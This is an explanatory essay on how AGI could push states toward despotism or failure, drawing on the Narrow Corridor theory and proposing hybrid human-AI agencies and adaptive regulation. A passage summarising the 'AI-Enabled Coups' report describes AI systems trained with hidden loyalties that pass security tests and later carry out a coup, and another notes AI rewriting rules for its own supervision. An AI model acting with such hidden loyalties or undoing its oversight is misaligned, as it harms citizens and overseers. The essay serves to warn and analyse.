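# Human Oversight and Adaptive Regulation as Safeguards Against Despotism and State Failure Under AGI

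## The balance of power between state and society

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, could give a government, or whoever controls it, the means to rule without the consent of the governed. It could also give companies and other private actors capabilities that leave the state unable to govern. Scholars of government and AI have proposed two kinds of safeguard against these dangers. One is keeping accountable people inside the institutions that AI systems help to run. The other is designing regulation from the start to be revised as the technology changes.

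*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) treats despotism and state failure as one problem. Its framework comes from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson examine why liberty has lasted in some countries and failed in others.

### The corridor and the Red Queen

Acemoglu and Robinson follow Thomas Hobbes in calling the state a Leviathan, and describe two ways it can fail its people. An Absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, provide services or enforce its laws. A Despotic Leviathan is strong enough to escape its society's control. In his lecture slides *Political Economy of Weak States*, Acemoglu (2017) wrote that the strong dominate the weak when there is no effective state, while a despotic state dominates everyone else. Liberty can last only in the narrow corridor between the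 two, where state and society are both strong and neither dominates. A state in this corridor is called a Shackled Leviathan.

In this theory, a weak state does not make people free. Communities without a state often limit violence through restrictive customs, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms", and breaking that cage requires a state. Freedom therefore depends heavily on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including collecting taxes, enforcing law and delivering services. In a passage that the Cato Institute quotes from the book, Acemoglu and Robinson consider this capacity as important as the shackles, provided that society can control it.

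The power of the state and the power of society have to grow together. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, a name that MIT News traces to a race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the runners must keep running to stay in place. In Britain between 1758 and 1833, for example, the state's revenue, spending and staff expanded, which gave people a reason to organise on the same scale. Popular protest, which had concerned local people and issues, turned into national campaigns by clubs and associations formed for the purpose.

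Bullock and colleagues give several reasons why the corridor is narrow. Officials and private groups keep trying to expand their power. The point of balance differs with a country's history and culture, so one country cannot simply copy another's institutions. Technology can also shift the balance from outside. Factory work, for instance, made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democratic governments adapted with social security and formal collective bargaining.

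### Why the contest settles in three places

Acemoglu and Robinson turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (*American Political Science Review*, 2022). The model's weak, despotic and inclusive states correspond to the Absent, Despotic and Shackled Leviathans.

The model has two players, an elite that controls the state and civil society. The elite has a stock of state capacity, and society has a stock of capacity to organise and act together, each measured from 0 to 1. Both stocks depreciate at a fixed rate, so a player that stops investing loses capacity. The two then compete for the economy's entire income, which goes to the winner. The elite wins if its capacity is at least as large as society's plus a random number, which is most often near zero.

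The results depend on two assumptions. The first is that extra capacity matters most when state and society are closely matched, because a small gain is then most likely to change who wins. When one is far ahead, extra capacity probably won't change the outcome, so neither has much reason to invest. The second is that capacity is harder to build from a low base. A tax service needs trained staff, offices and supervision before it can collect much, and a protest movement first needs an organisation.

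If the elite and society start roughly level, each has a strong incentive to invest. Their investments keep them level, and both reach the maximum. If the elite starts well ahead, society no longer invests enough to offset the depreciation of its capacity. Society falls below the threshold where rebuilding becomes harder and ends with no capacity. The elite, with no rival left, stops short of the maximum. If society starts well ahead, the roles are reversed and the state withers. All three outcomes are stable, meaning that after a small disturbance the players' incentives lead them back to the same outcome.

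Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a despotic state ends up with less capacity than an inclusive one, and they support this by comparing three European cases. In Brandenburg-Prussia, the ruler won the right to collect taxes himself in 1653 and then overrode the representative Estates. Swiss cantons had been swearing oaths of mutual defence since 1291 and refused judges from outside. Montenegro's clans revolted when their prince tried to raise taxes in 1853. By 1860, they estimate, taxes took about 10 percent of national income in Switzerland and 5 percent in Prussia. The Swiss figure is uncertain because central taxes came to only 1.8 percent of national income, and the allowance for cantonal taxes relies on data that begin in 1965.

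The model also implies that the same shock can have opposite effects. Habsburg threats pushed the Swiss cantons into a union they controlled, while the Thirty Years War helped tip Prussia into despotism, and long wars with the Ottomans left Montenegro without a real state. By this logic, a technology that strengthens governments could rescue a failing state but make a balanced one despotic.

All three outcomes are possible when the players are sufficiently impatient. If they care enough about the future, they reach the inclusive outcome wherever they start.

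### A numerical illustration

The figures below are illustrative and use arbitrary units. State and society each begin with power 10, and the corridor is any ratio of state power to society's power between 0.67 and 1.5.

| Change | State | Society | Ratio | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | Inside |
| State doubles, society gains 20 percent | 20 | 12 | 1.67 | Despotic side |
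| Society doubles, state gains 20 percent | 12 | 20 | 0.60 | Absent side |
| Both double | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | Inside |

The second row illustrates the Red Queen effect, because society has grown stronger but has still lost its hold on the state. To stay inside the corridor, its strength would have had to rise by a third, to 13.3.

In the formal model, the contest between state and society depends on the difference between their capacities, not the ratio. The ratio is 1.43 both when a state with a capacity of 10 faces a society with a capacity of 7 and when the capacities are 20 and 14. But the difference doubles from 3 to 6, so the second contest is more lopsided in the model.

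The ratio's most serious omission is private companies, which can form a third centre of power. Suppose that state and society each score 20, but 14 of society's points belong to one company with exclusive control of an AGI system. The ratio is 1.00, well inside the corridor, yet the state has more than three times the power of the remaining citizens, and the company has more than twice their power. If the company then works for the government, its points should count towards the state. The ratio also leaves out who within the state controls its power, and how fast each side can respond to the other.

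### Putting countries on the map

*The Narrow Corridor* describes national histories as paths through a space of state and society power, but it doesn't plot them. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, tried to plot these paths using four large language models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The models scored state power and society power in twelve countries from 0 to 10, decade by decade. For each decade, a model first listed the events and trends that affected either power, then gave its scores, using its scores for all earlier decades as context. The exercise cost about $15.

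The models placed most countries where the book would. Britain stayed in the corridor throughout. China left it on the despotic side after 1949, as did Iran after 1979. Chile left with the 1973 coup and returned after 1990. Zambia was the exception, because Songhori had listed it as a state that exists mainly on paper, but the models placed it inside the corridor by 2020.

Songhori checked these paths against V-Dem, a large project that pools the judgements of country experts. The society scores often matched V-Dem's well over whole histories, but any two series that rise over a century will do that. Changes from one decade to the next are a harder test. On these, the correlation for society power was 0.66 in China and 0.21 in Britain, and for state power it was 0.24 in China and 0.07 in Britain. The state power correlations are low partly because the V-Dem measure covers control of territory,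 which barely changes once a state is established. Agreement among the four models was moderate, measured by a coefficient for which researchers usually look for 0.8. It was 0.68 for state power, and for society power it was 0.70 in the paper's text but 0.66 in its table.

The history also contains mistakes. The account of the Congo puts Mobutu's rule before independence in 1960, but he seized full power in 1965. Because each score builds on the earlier ones, a mistake in one decade can affect a country's scores in all the decades that follow.

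The larger worry is circularity. Songhori acknowledges that the models have very probably trained on V-Dem, so a match with its data may be recall. The models may also be recalling the book's argument, since the scoring prompt names *The Narrow Corridor*. In the one exchange that Songhori prints in full, on Britain from 1829 to 1838, the model's list of events ends with a note that Acemoglu and Robinson treat the period as movement within the corridor. That note then went into the request for a score, and a score produced with the expected answer already supplied can do little to confirm it. The exercise also did not find the corridor's edges. Songhori drew them by hand, as a band that widens when both powers grow, and gave no numerical cutoff.

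### The case against two players

In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, a review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, the economist Avinash Dixit (2021) admired the historical range of Acemoglu and Robinson's book but thought it left many questions open. Dixit argued that "state" and "society" are each too coarse a category. Both contain groups that compete and combine with one another and with groups in the other category, and Dixit thought a good theory would account for those interactions. Dixit also wanted Acemoglu and Robinson to address the historical examples that go against their thesis.

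The formal model, published a year later, is the closest thing to a reply, and it answers the second objection better than the first. In the model, a war or a new technology can have opposite effects in different countries, so a case that breaks a simple rule need not refute the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson also make testable predictions, including that state capacity grows highest where state and society are balanced, and that despotism becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. But because the same cause can have opposite effects, the theory needs an independent measure of where each country started. Without one, it can fit any history after the fact, and Songhori's results suggest that no such measure is available for state power.

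Dixit's first objection still holds, because the model treats the elite as one player and society as another, with no place for a company that rivals both. This is a serious gap in a theory of AGI.

According to the Mercatus Center's summary of her review, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey faulted Acemoglu and Robinson for welcoming an ever bigger state so long as society somehow cages it, and for playing down the role of ideas in the rise of liberalism. The model does little to ease her concern about a growing state, since state capacity is highest in its inclusive outcome.

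### What Bullock, Hammond and Krier add

Bullock and colleagues apply the corridor to a technology that could strengthen either the state or society. They define AGI as "Expert AGI", a level on a published scale of AI performance at which a system does at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on many different kinds of mental work. Their introduction sets a higher bar that covers all decision-making tasks. The difference matters for oversight because some human experts can still outperform a system at the 90th percentile and catch its errors, while there may be no such experts at the higher bar.

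Their thesis is that liberal institutions are a temporary balance that rests partly on technology, and that AGI could upset it by enlarging the state's powers of surveillance and control or by spreading comparable powers among people and groups whom the state cannot govern. They follow the effects through three levels of government:

- Single decisions, such as whether to audit a taxpayer. The American tax agency's software singles out claims for a low-income tax credit partly because those returns are simple enough for fixed rules. Bullock and colleagues expect more capable AI to weigh context and to cope with the complicated returns of the rich. They worry about who would answer for its mistakes.
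- Organisations, where leaders divide up the work and assign the power to decide. As software takes over more decisions, control may gather in very few hands.
- Democratic processes, such as elections and public consultation, which set the goals that agencies pursue. An AI proxy could speak for a citizen who lacks the time to take part, but it could also misjudge that citizen's views or fall to manipulation.

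The recommendations fill less than two pages of a 33-page text. Bullock and colleagues want investment in technologies that protect privacy and in methods for explaining how AI systems reach their outputs. They call on governments to combine AI with human administrators, adapt regulation and competition law to private actors who use AGI, and try out large-scale public deliberation. They also urge policymakers to rehearse possible failures and experiment with new institutions, from local trials to international norms. They do not specify which powers people should keep, who should review a rule, or what event should force a review.

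Two of the proposals need clearer definitions before anyone can judge them. One is the hybrid design, an institution in which AI systems do part of the work and identified humans keep defined powers and responsibility. In a benefits agency, for example, an AI system might collect the records and draft each decision, while a named official could change the draft, would have to sign every refusal, and would answer for it on appeal. According to Bullock and colleagues, the official contributes accountability, moral judgement and loyalty to the public. The case for the design cannot rest on the official doing the task better, because they concede that AGI may outperform human decision-makers on scale, cost and quality, to the point where good government would all but require automation.

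Adaptive regulation sets out in advance how it will be monitored, reviewed and changed. For example, a licensing rule for AI models might require that the rule be reviewed every year, and sooner if a model passes a specified capability test. Bullock and colleagues call for "adaptive regulatory mechanisms" in their abstract, but the body of their paper describes a different kind, in which AGI adjusts rules in real time "without requiring constant human intervention". If those rules covered AI itself, adaptive regulation of this kind would undo human oversight, because AI systems would be rewriting the terms of their own supervision.

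## How AGI could produce an overpowering state or a failing one

AGI could push a country out of the narrow corridor, towards either despotism or state failure. Each could happen in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others. Economists have measured how police forces in China buy facial recognition and what then happens to protest. The case for most of the other ways rests on scenarios and on reasoning from how governments work today.

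### Cheap surveillance and near-perfect enforcement

The cost of labour has always limited surveillance. Suppose a city has 10,000 cameras and one officer can watch ten screens. Watching every camera around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 3,000 officers, so police mostly look at recordings after someone has reported a crime. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to analyse the feeds continuously. As monitoring becomes cheaper, they expect governments to enforce existing laws more strictly and to start watching activities they now ignore.

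At the extreme, even trivial offences would always bring a penalty, which Bullock and colleagues call "perfect enforcement". Their example is the American road safety regulator's 2022 recall of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software for making rolling stops, in which a car slows at a stop sign without halting completely. Human drivers regularly do this at empty junctions, and traffic officers judge when it matters. With software, the regulator could see the behaviour in every car and have Tesla remove it from all of them. Bullock and colleagues think people would find the same strictness draconian if a government applied it to them.

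They appear to be wrong in attributing the rolling stops to training on human driving data. Tesla programmed them as a feature and only later adopted software trained end to end on human driving. The point about enforcement still holds, but the recall is a mild example of it, because the regulator corrected a product and punished no driver.

Bullock and colleagues also see a possible benefit in software enforcing bad laws to the letter, because everyone can then see that the laws are bad and legislators may fix them. That depends on legislators answering to the public. An unaccountable government could keep the strict rules and enforce them selectively. If nearly everyone breaks some rule and the government has a record of every breach, it can find a genuine offence by almost any critic it wants to silence. Cheap monitoring therefore mainly benefits whoever controls the records and decides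 whom to prosecute. Today the cost of police time, limits on combining records, and independent courts all hinder such selective prosecution. AI removes only the first of these obstacles, but the other two have been needed less while watching everyone was too expensive.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI helps a government control its people. It examines whether local authorities in China buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the purchases reduce later unrest. The data cover 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a global database of news reports. They also include about 28,000 public-security purchases from facial-recognition firms, identified among almost three million government contracts.

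The analysis compares each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, with itself over time, and adjusts for changes that affected the whole country. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. Based on the paper's summary statistics, that is roughly 0.7 extra contracts for every 18 extra events, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and rose most in the quarter after it, which suggests that the police were reacting to the unrest.

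A local economic slump or another hidden cause might still explain both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues tried to rule this out using the weather. On days of unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether people in an area also take to the streets, and thunder has no obvious connection to police budgets. Purchases also rose after the unrest that weather predicted, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. This method works only if weather affects purchases solely through unrest. Weather by itself did not predict purchases, which supports the assumption without proving it.

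The effect on later unrest is harder to measure. Police buy the most facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that usually encourages unrest, and found that it led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had accumulated more facial recognition. Similar technology in public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result is less likely to merely reflect that some prefectures are richer or more modern.

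The purchases also changed police forces and their suppliers. Forces that had bought more AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. Within two years of winning a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a supplier had produced about ten more software products (a 48.6 percent increase), some of them for commercial customers. Suppliers also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Protest thus led the state to buy technology that reduced protest, and the sales helped firms develop more of it.

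Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression. News reports are an imperfect measure of unrest in a country with censorship, although the counts closely match those from Radio Free Asia, which the Chinese state does not control. For the theory of the corridor, the study's main limitation is that China was already despotic. The study shows AI helping a despotic state remain despotic, which is easier than making a balanced state despotic.

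In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, which covers more countries than their earlier work, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and more likely to import it from China, especially after unrest at home. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported no such bias in AI imports from the United States. The weak democracies are the most relevant cases because they may be close to the edge of the corridor. Their imports coincide with a wider decline in the quality of their institutions, but it is unclear from the timing whether surveillance weakens institutions or governments that are already dismantling them buy surveillance.

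### Rule without soldiers and officials

A ruler who can watch everyone still needs people to make arrests. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Officials usually resist more quietly, such as by delaying, asking for the order in writing or telling a journalist. A ruler who expects this resistance may never give the order, so the check can work even when nobody sees it.

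AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the check. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

- AI loyal to one leader. A head of state or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that follow only that person's orders. The leader would no longer have to win anyone over. At present AI cannot replace most soldiers and officials, so the leader still needs their cooperation.
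- Hidden loyalties. People who run an AI project could train its systems to serve them secretly. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army had deployed them. The likely beneficiaries work inside the developer, and the obstacles are colleagues who might notice and armed forces that do not yet depend on such systems.
- Exclusive access. A few senior people in a company or government could keep for themselves a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons design. They could use it to gather power until a coup was feasible. Competition between developers makes this difficult, since a rival's system may be nearly as good.

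The three can reinforce one another. For example, a group with exclusive access to the best system could use it to build hidden loyalties into the systems it supplies to the army. All of this is projection, and no government has fallen to a coup of this kind. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar offer it as a warning and propose remedies, including audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of the most capable systems.

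Much depends on whom AGI systems obey. Bullock and colleagues list fewer "principal-agent problems", which arise when the people who carry out a decision have aims of their own, among the possible benefits of AGI. This would help an elected government carry out its policies without officials distorting them. But officials' own aims can also lead them to refuse an unlawful order, which perfectly obedient AGI systems would carry out as faithfully as any other.

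Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and such systems might refuse more consistently than frightened conscripts. Whoever could change the training would then hold the power. Bullock and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI agents can reliably match the loyalties of human officials. The closest thing to evidence of AI replacing human enforcers is the fall in police hiring in China, which is far less than replacing all police officers.

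Rulers depend on the general population as well as on soldiers and officials. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers a future in which neither a country's output nor its military strength depends on the size of its population. The elite would have less reason to pay for public education or tolerate democratic institutions. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention.

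### Agencies and courts that cannot keep up

A state could fail under AGI because people and companies can adopt AI faster than the government can. A person or a small company can start using a new AI model the day it is released, while a public agency may first need a budget, a tender, a security review and sometimes a change in the law. Bullock and colleagues warn that hostile groups could use this head start to undermine elections or coordinate an insurgency. Businesses with no hostile purpose could also move faster than anyone can supervise them.

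A government can buy AI and still lag behind private organisations. Bullock and colleagues cite a field test in which a tax department used a machine-learning model to find bogus firms. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for tracking and following up cases. This is only one department, however, and private organisations have delays too. Bullock and colleagues also report that employers' restrictions and a lack of training often keep workers from using ChatGPT. There is good evidence that government can be slow to use AI, but much less that private organisations as a whole are steadily getting further ahead.

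AI-written filings could overload the state even if nobody intended harm. AI makes it much cheaper to write an appeal, an objection or a lawsuit, but someone still has to decide each one. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 appeals a month and can decide 1,100. If AI doubles the number of appeals to 2,000, the backlog grows by 900 a month. After a year it reaches 10,800, which is nearly ten months of work even if no new appeals arrive.

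Many of those appeals could be sound and come from people who could never afford a lawyer, and the change would benefit them. Delay also helps anyone who wants to postpone a decision, such as a company facing a fine. Court fees, the price of legal work and penalties for frivolous claims now limit the number of appeals. AI mainly lowers the price of legal work, and if governments raised court fees to compensate, they would shut out some of the people who had just gained access.

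The paralysis of a court system by AI-generated appeals remains a projection. In *AI at the Brink*, Carvão, Ancheva and Atir (2025) imagine the leading economies in 2028, with AI legal agents filing so many appeals and counterappeals that the courts stop working. They also interviewed 49 people from Congress and the AI industry, but the interviews were about priorities and tensions in AI policy and are not evidence that this will happen.

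Agencies could use AI to handle the flood of cases. If the cost of deciding a case falls as fast as the cost of filing one, they could avoid a backlog. But the pressure to keep up gives agencies a strong reason to let software make the decisions and to leave officials little time to check them. Trying to avoid state failure could therefore weaken human oversight and give more control to whoever runs the software.

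### The contest over legibility

A government can regulate only what it can measure. The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to mean the degree to which a state can see and measure what happens in society. Registers of births and deaths make a population legible, and financial reports do the same for companies. With AI, a government could combine such records with live data to follow individuals and wider trends in far more detail.

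The people under observation can use AI too. Bullock and colleagues expect it to help them build intricate financial structures, disguise their communications and invent identities that ordinary analysis can't penetrate. If billions of AI agents are making deals for their users, the volume alone could make activity just as hard to analyze, even if no one is trying to hide anything. Bullock and colleagues call the result a "legibility arms race".

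Digital money has already made economic activity easier for states to track in some ways and harder in others. Electronic payments leave records that cash does not, and Bullock and colleagues write that these payments have helped suppress black markets in countries such as India. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, however, gave money launderers a new tool. Bitcoin transactions are public, but the record does not name the people behind them, so a government can see every transaction and still not know whom to tax or arrest.

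It is hard to say who would win such a race. The state can compel people to hand over records and can punish those who refuse. People who want to hide need only one gap in the rules, and they can change their methods before the state updates them. The outcome may well differ between groups. An employee with one salary and one bank account has few ways to hide money, while a wealthy investor can pay for complex arrangements that conceal it. The same state could then be overpowering for most of its citizens and nearly absent for a few. A single score for the state's power, like those in the earlier illustration, would not show this difference.

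A loss of legibility would hurt the state most in taxation, because everything else it does needs money. Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the paper with Bullock, had described this problem two years earlier in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). In his scenario for the 2030s, income shifts from wages to capital, and AI accountants make tax affairs more complicated, for instance through convoluted partnerships. Tax revenue declines, and the share of returns that the IRS can audit collapses.

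### Services and loyalty move to private providers

The tax problem is part of a larger argument about what happens if AI advances quickly and the American government hardly changes. Hammond starts from transaction costs, which are the costs of finding people to deal with, bargaining with them and checking that they keep their word. Many public institutions exist because these costs are high. For example, cities regulated taxis partly because passengers could not tell a good driver from a dangerous one.

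Ride-hailing apps used ratings and tracking to make trips easier to monitor. Hammond reports that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and private platforms took over much of the work of governing the market. He expects AI to do the same in many other fields. AI judges would settle commercial disputes in an afternoon, while insurers and platforms would monitor food and workplaces continuously and cover far more than public inspectors do. Families would leave public schools for AI tutors, and neighbourhoods would run their own surveillance networks.

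In the strongest version of the argument, the state weakens without anyone attacking it, as people choose better private services. People who have left the public schools and courts then have less reason to pay for them or vote to improve them, a step that Hammond leaves mostly implicit. The services get worse and more people leave. They may also shift their loyalty to the private providers, because people tend to support whoever protects and employs them, and Hammond expects many of the remaining office jobs to depend openly on patronage.

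A government could stop the decline by reforming itself, but Hammond thinks procurement rules, judicial review, the Senate filibuster and public sector unions would slow the American government too much. In his scenario, it hands more of its functions to contractors until it can no longer perform them itself. By the 2040s, some individuals are as powerful as today's large corporations, and many cities have turned themselves into company towns.

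These towns would still have surveillance, with checkpoints that scan every vehicle and record who is in it. Hammond points out that private organisations do not have to respect people's rights in the way governments do. He answers that people can leave a private community they dislike. That protects them only if they can afford to live somewhere else and the alternatives have different rules.

Hammond presents this as informed speculation and does not think it inevitable. In his scenario, countries with high trust and ministerial systems of government carry out sweeping reforms, and some remain open societies with capable digital governments like Estonia's. His best historical example, the rise of ride-hailing apps, is also weaker than it looks, because New York kept the power to regulate the market the apps transformed. Its taxi commission still licenses ride-hailing drivers, and in 2018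 the city paused most new licences for their vehicles. The example does show how quickly people can abandon a publicly regulated service when a more convenient one appears.

### Why a dominant AI company belongs to both dangers

Hammond imagines many private providers competing for customers. Carvalho describes how AI might instead concentrate power in one or two companies. In this scenario, governments want economic growth and fear falling behind foreign rivals, so they give AI companies lighter rules than other businesses. The companies use this advantage to buy firms in other industries, such as energy and logistics. Because AI matters to national security, governments then bring the companies into partnership with their security services.

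A few companies would eventually control much of the world's capacity for mental work. Carvalho argues that they could withdraw a service that a whole country needs, as a trade union does in a national strike. They could also ruin a single business by cutting off its access. Earlier industrial giants had less of this power, partly because they made particular goods in particular places, while an AI company can sell the same general system everywhere. Governments also took control of factories in major wars, as when Ford switched from cars to bombers. AI would be important to national security in peacetime too.

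Such a company would weaken the state because the government would depend on a business it is supposed to regulate. Officials would hesitate to heavily fine the supplier that runs their tax system, and they might need the supplier's own experts to tell them whether it had broken the law. The company would also concentrate power over citizens, since it could watch them, influence what they read and decide who may use its systems. The state could therefore fail while the company became an overpowering ruler.

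A president could also gain control of the company, and with it ready-made tools for surveillance and administration and the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Executives with hidden influence over government AI could reach a similar position. This makes the problem hard to solve by shifting power between the company and the government. A state takeover of the company could create a despotic state, while leaving the company alone could make the state dependent on it.

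No company has this much power today. Several developers compete, and governments can still tax them, fine them and block their mergers. Carvalho says that the route to concentration depends on how well the leading companies are protected from competition, particularly on how cheaply others can match their best models. Cheap imitation would prevent one company from dominating, but it would also give the same capabilities to many more people, including some whom the state cannot monitor.

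## Dividing government decisions between officials and AI systems

A hybrid agency has to choose which tasks to give to software and which to officials for each kind of decision. Governments have faced this choice since they first bought computers, and their experience shows that officials can easily remain the decision-makers in name when they no longer control the decision.

### Where discretion goes when computers arrive

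Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful options in a particular case. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how this freedom changed in two Dutch agencies, one handling student grants and the other traffic fines.

The officials who awarded student grants were originally "street-level" bureaucrats, who dealt with people directly and judged each case. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education.

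Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the rules grew more detailed and officials had less leeway. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for every grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks only typed in the forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy.

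In the final stage, called system-level bureaucracy, software decides cases and its designers make the important choices. Students applying for grants, for example, enter their own data, the tax authority supplies their parents' income, and no clerk handles the application. The designers still exercise discretion, because someone has to decide what a vague phrase in the law means before a computer can apply it. The designers of the student grant software built in their own reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. A designer's mistake affects more people than a single official's because the software applies it to every case.

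Officials also lost discretion over traffic fines. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Cameras and a central collection agency then took over, fines became fixed, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in automating decisions, partly because software is not swayed by seeing, for example, that someone came by car. They cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when software supported the whole decision. Most of the errors occurred where software supported only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. They therefore suggest that the screen-level agency, which most resembles a hybrid of officials and software, may be the worst of their three types of agency. Their remedies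 include parliamentary checks on how the law is translated into software, public access to the decision rules, and hardship clauses that let officials make exceptions.

Their account covers agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under "if this, then that" rules. Laws that only list the interests an official must weigh were much harder to program, so people kept doing a good deal of government work. AGI would remove that difficulty.

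### Artificial discretion

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) propose deciding how much of a task to automate based on how much discretion it requires. They use "artificial discretion" to mean the use of AI to assist or replace an official's judgement. Governments can use AI to turn images or text into structured data, to find patterns and make predictions, or to complete a task without a person. They consider full automation appropriate for tasks that need little discretion, such as issuing parking tickets, but think AI should support the official when a task is less structured or its goals are harder to define.

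This rule depends on AI being worse than people at judgement. Young and colleagues thought AI would be cheaper at any separate task it could complete, but would become less effective once a task required more than some unknown amount of discretion. AGI would by definition match skilled officials at judgement too, so the rule would no longer reserve any tasks for people. Bullock and colleagues expect governments with AGI to assign most tasks by default to "artificial bureaucrats", AI agents that fill a whole role in an organisation. Three agents might replace a policy analyst, with one reviewing the regulations, another checking the case law and a third contacting outside parties for data. A human administrator would approve or reject the result.

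Bullock and colleagues give two reasons to keep people involved even when AI would decide better. First, nobody can punish an AI system as they could a person, so the fear of dismissal or prosecution does not restrain it as it does officials. Second, if many agencies use the same underlying model, one fault can cause harm in all of them at once, while most oversight is local. *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023) adds a moral version of the second reason, arguing that AI systems often behave like indifferent bureaucrats and make an agency's attitude to the public uniform. Variation among human officials is unfair, but it also means that an agency rarely makes the same harsh choice in every case.

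McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, objects to the idea that an algorithm has discretion. McCann warns that software reduces the discretion that the law gave to people. If McCann is right, an official who always follows the software has failed to make a choice that the law required, and cannot defend the decision by saying that the system made it.

Public records suggest that governments have mostly kept AI in a supporting role but are moving beyond it. The American government's 2023 inventory listed over 1,000 uses of AI. Bullock and colleagues found that most produced or simplified data or supported decisions, and none was an agent completing varied, complex tasks by itself. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.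 In December 2025 the Food and Drug Administration offered all its staff optional AI agents for work such as product reviews and inspections. The auditors' count does not separate agents from chatbots, and neither it nor the Food and Drug Administration's announcement shows how often software acts without an official's approval.

### Four ways to divide the work

The most cautious arrangement is for AI to advise and an official to decide. The official who signs is answerable for the decision, and the agency is answerable for giving that person enough time and information. This arrangement fails when officials sign out of habit, as happened with the Dutch student grants. An official who must approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which may be too little even to open the file, so the signature provides little oversight. The next section covers experiments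 on how well people review machine advice.

An AI system could instead make the decisions while an official supervises and can intervene. The supervisor is responsible for decisions that he or she could reasonably have stopped, and senior managers are responsible for making it possible to stop them. This suits decisions that take effect slowly. If the agency sends a letter two weeks before it changes a payment, the supervisor has two weeks to act, but he or she has no real chance to intervene when money moves within seconds.

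Under a third arrangement, AI decides and an official hears appeals. The agency is responsible for the first decision and the appeals officer for the second. Officials can concentrate on disputed cases, but no official reviews the cases of people who do not appeal. Suppose 5,000 of an agency's 100,000 decisions are wrong and one in ten of the people affected by those mistakes appeals and wins. The agency corrects 500 mistakes and leaves 4,500 in place. People who are ill, cannot understand the decision letter or have moved house are often the least likely to appeal, so a low appeal rate is poor evidence that the decisions are right.

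Finally, people could set the goals and audit the results, leaving AI to handle every case. Ministers and senior managers would answer for the goals, and auditors for the checks. An agency can meet a badly chosen goal by doing harm. For example, an agency whose only target is to reduce overpayments can meet it by refusing valid claims. Good average results can also hide bad treatment of a small group, and an audit finds the damage only afterwards. This arrangement also gives the most power to whoever sets the goals. A later section discusses this danger of control from the top.

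In all four, someone also has to answer for the design. When an agency holds only the official at the end of the process responsible, that person takes the blame for the choices of designers the public never sees.

### A rule for allocating decisions

An agency can choose among these arrangements by asking how much harm a wrong decision would do, whether a later correction would undo that harm, how much discretion the law allows, and how many such decisions the agency makes.

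The division should depend first on a decision's stakes and reversibility, because they determine whether correcting a mistake afterward is good enough. A payment that arrives $20 short is easy to correct. If a family loses its income and then its home, repaying the money a year later does not restore the home. An official should decide before anything takes effect when the harm is serious and hard to undo. AI can handle decisions where the harm is minor and reversible, with officials hearing appeals.

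Discretion matters because the public has a claim to know who weighed one value against another, and to be able to remove them, however good AI becomes at weighing values. This is a different reason from the one Young and colleagues gave. The more a decision involves choosing between values, the stronger the case for leaving it to a person who must explain it. Decisions that set rules for everyone should stay with people who answer to voters.

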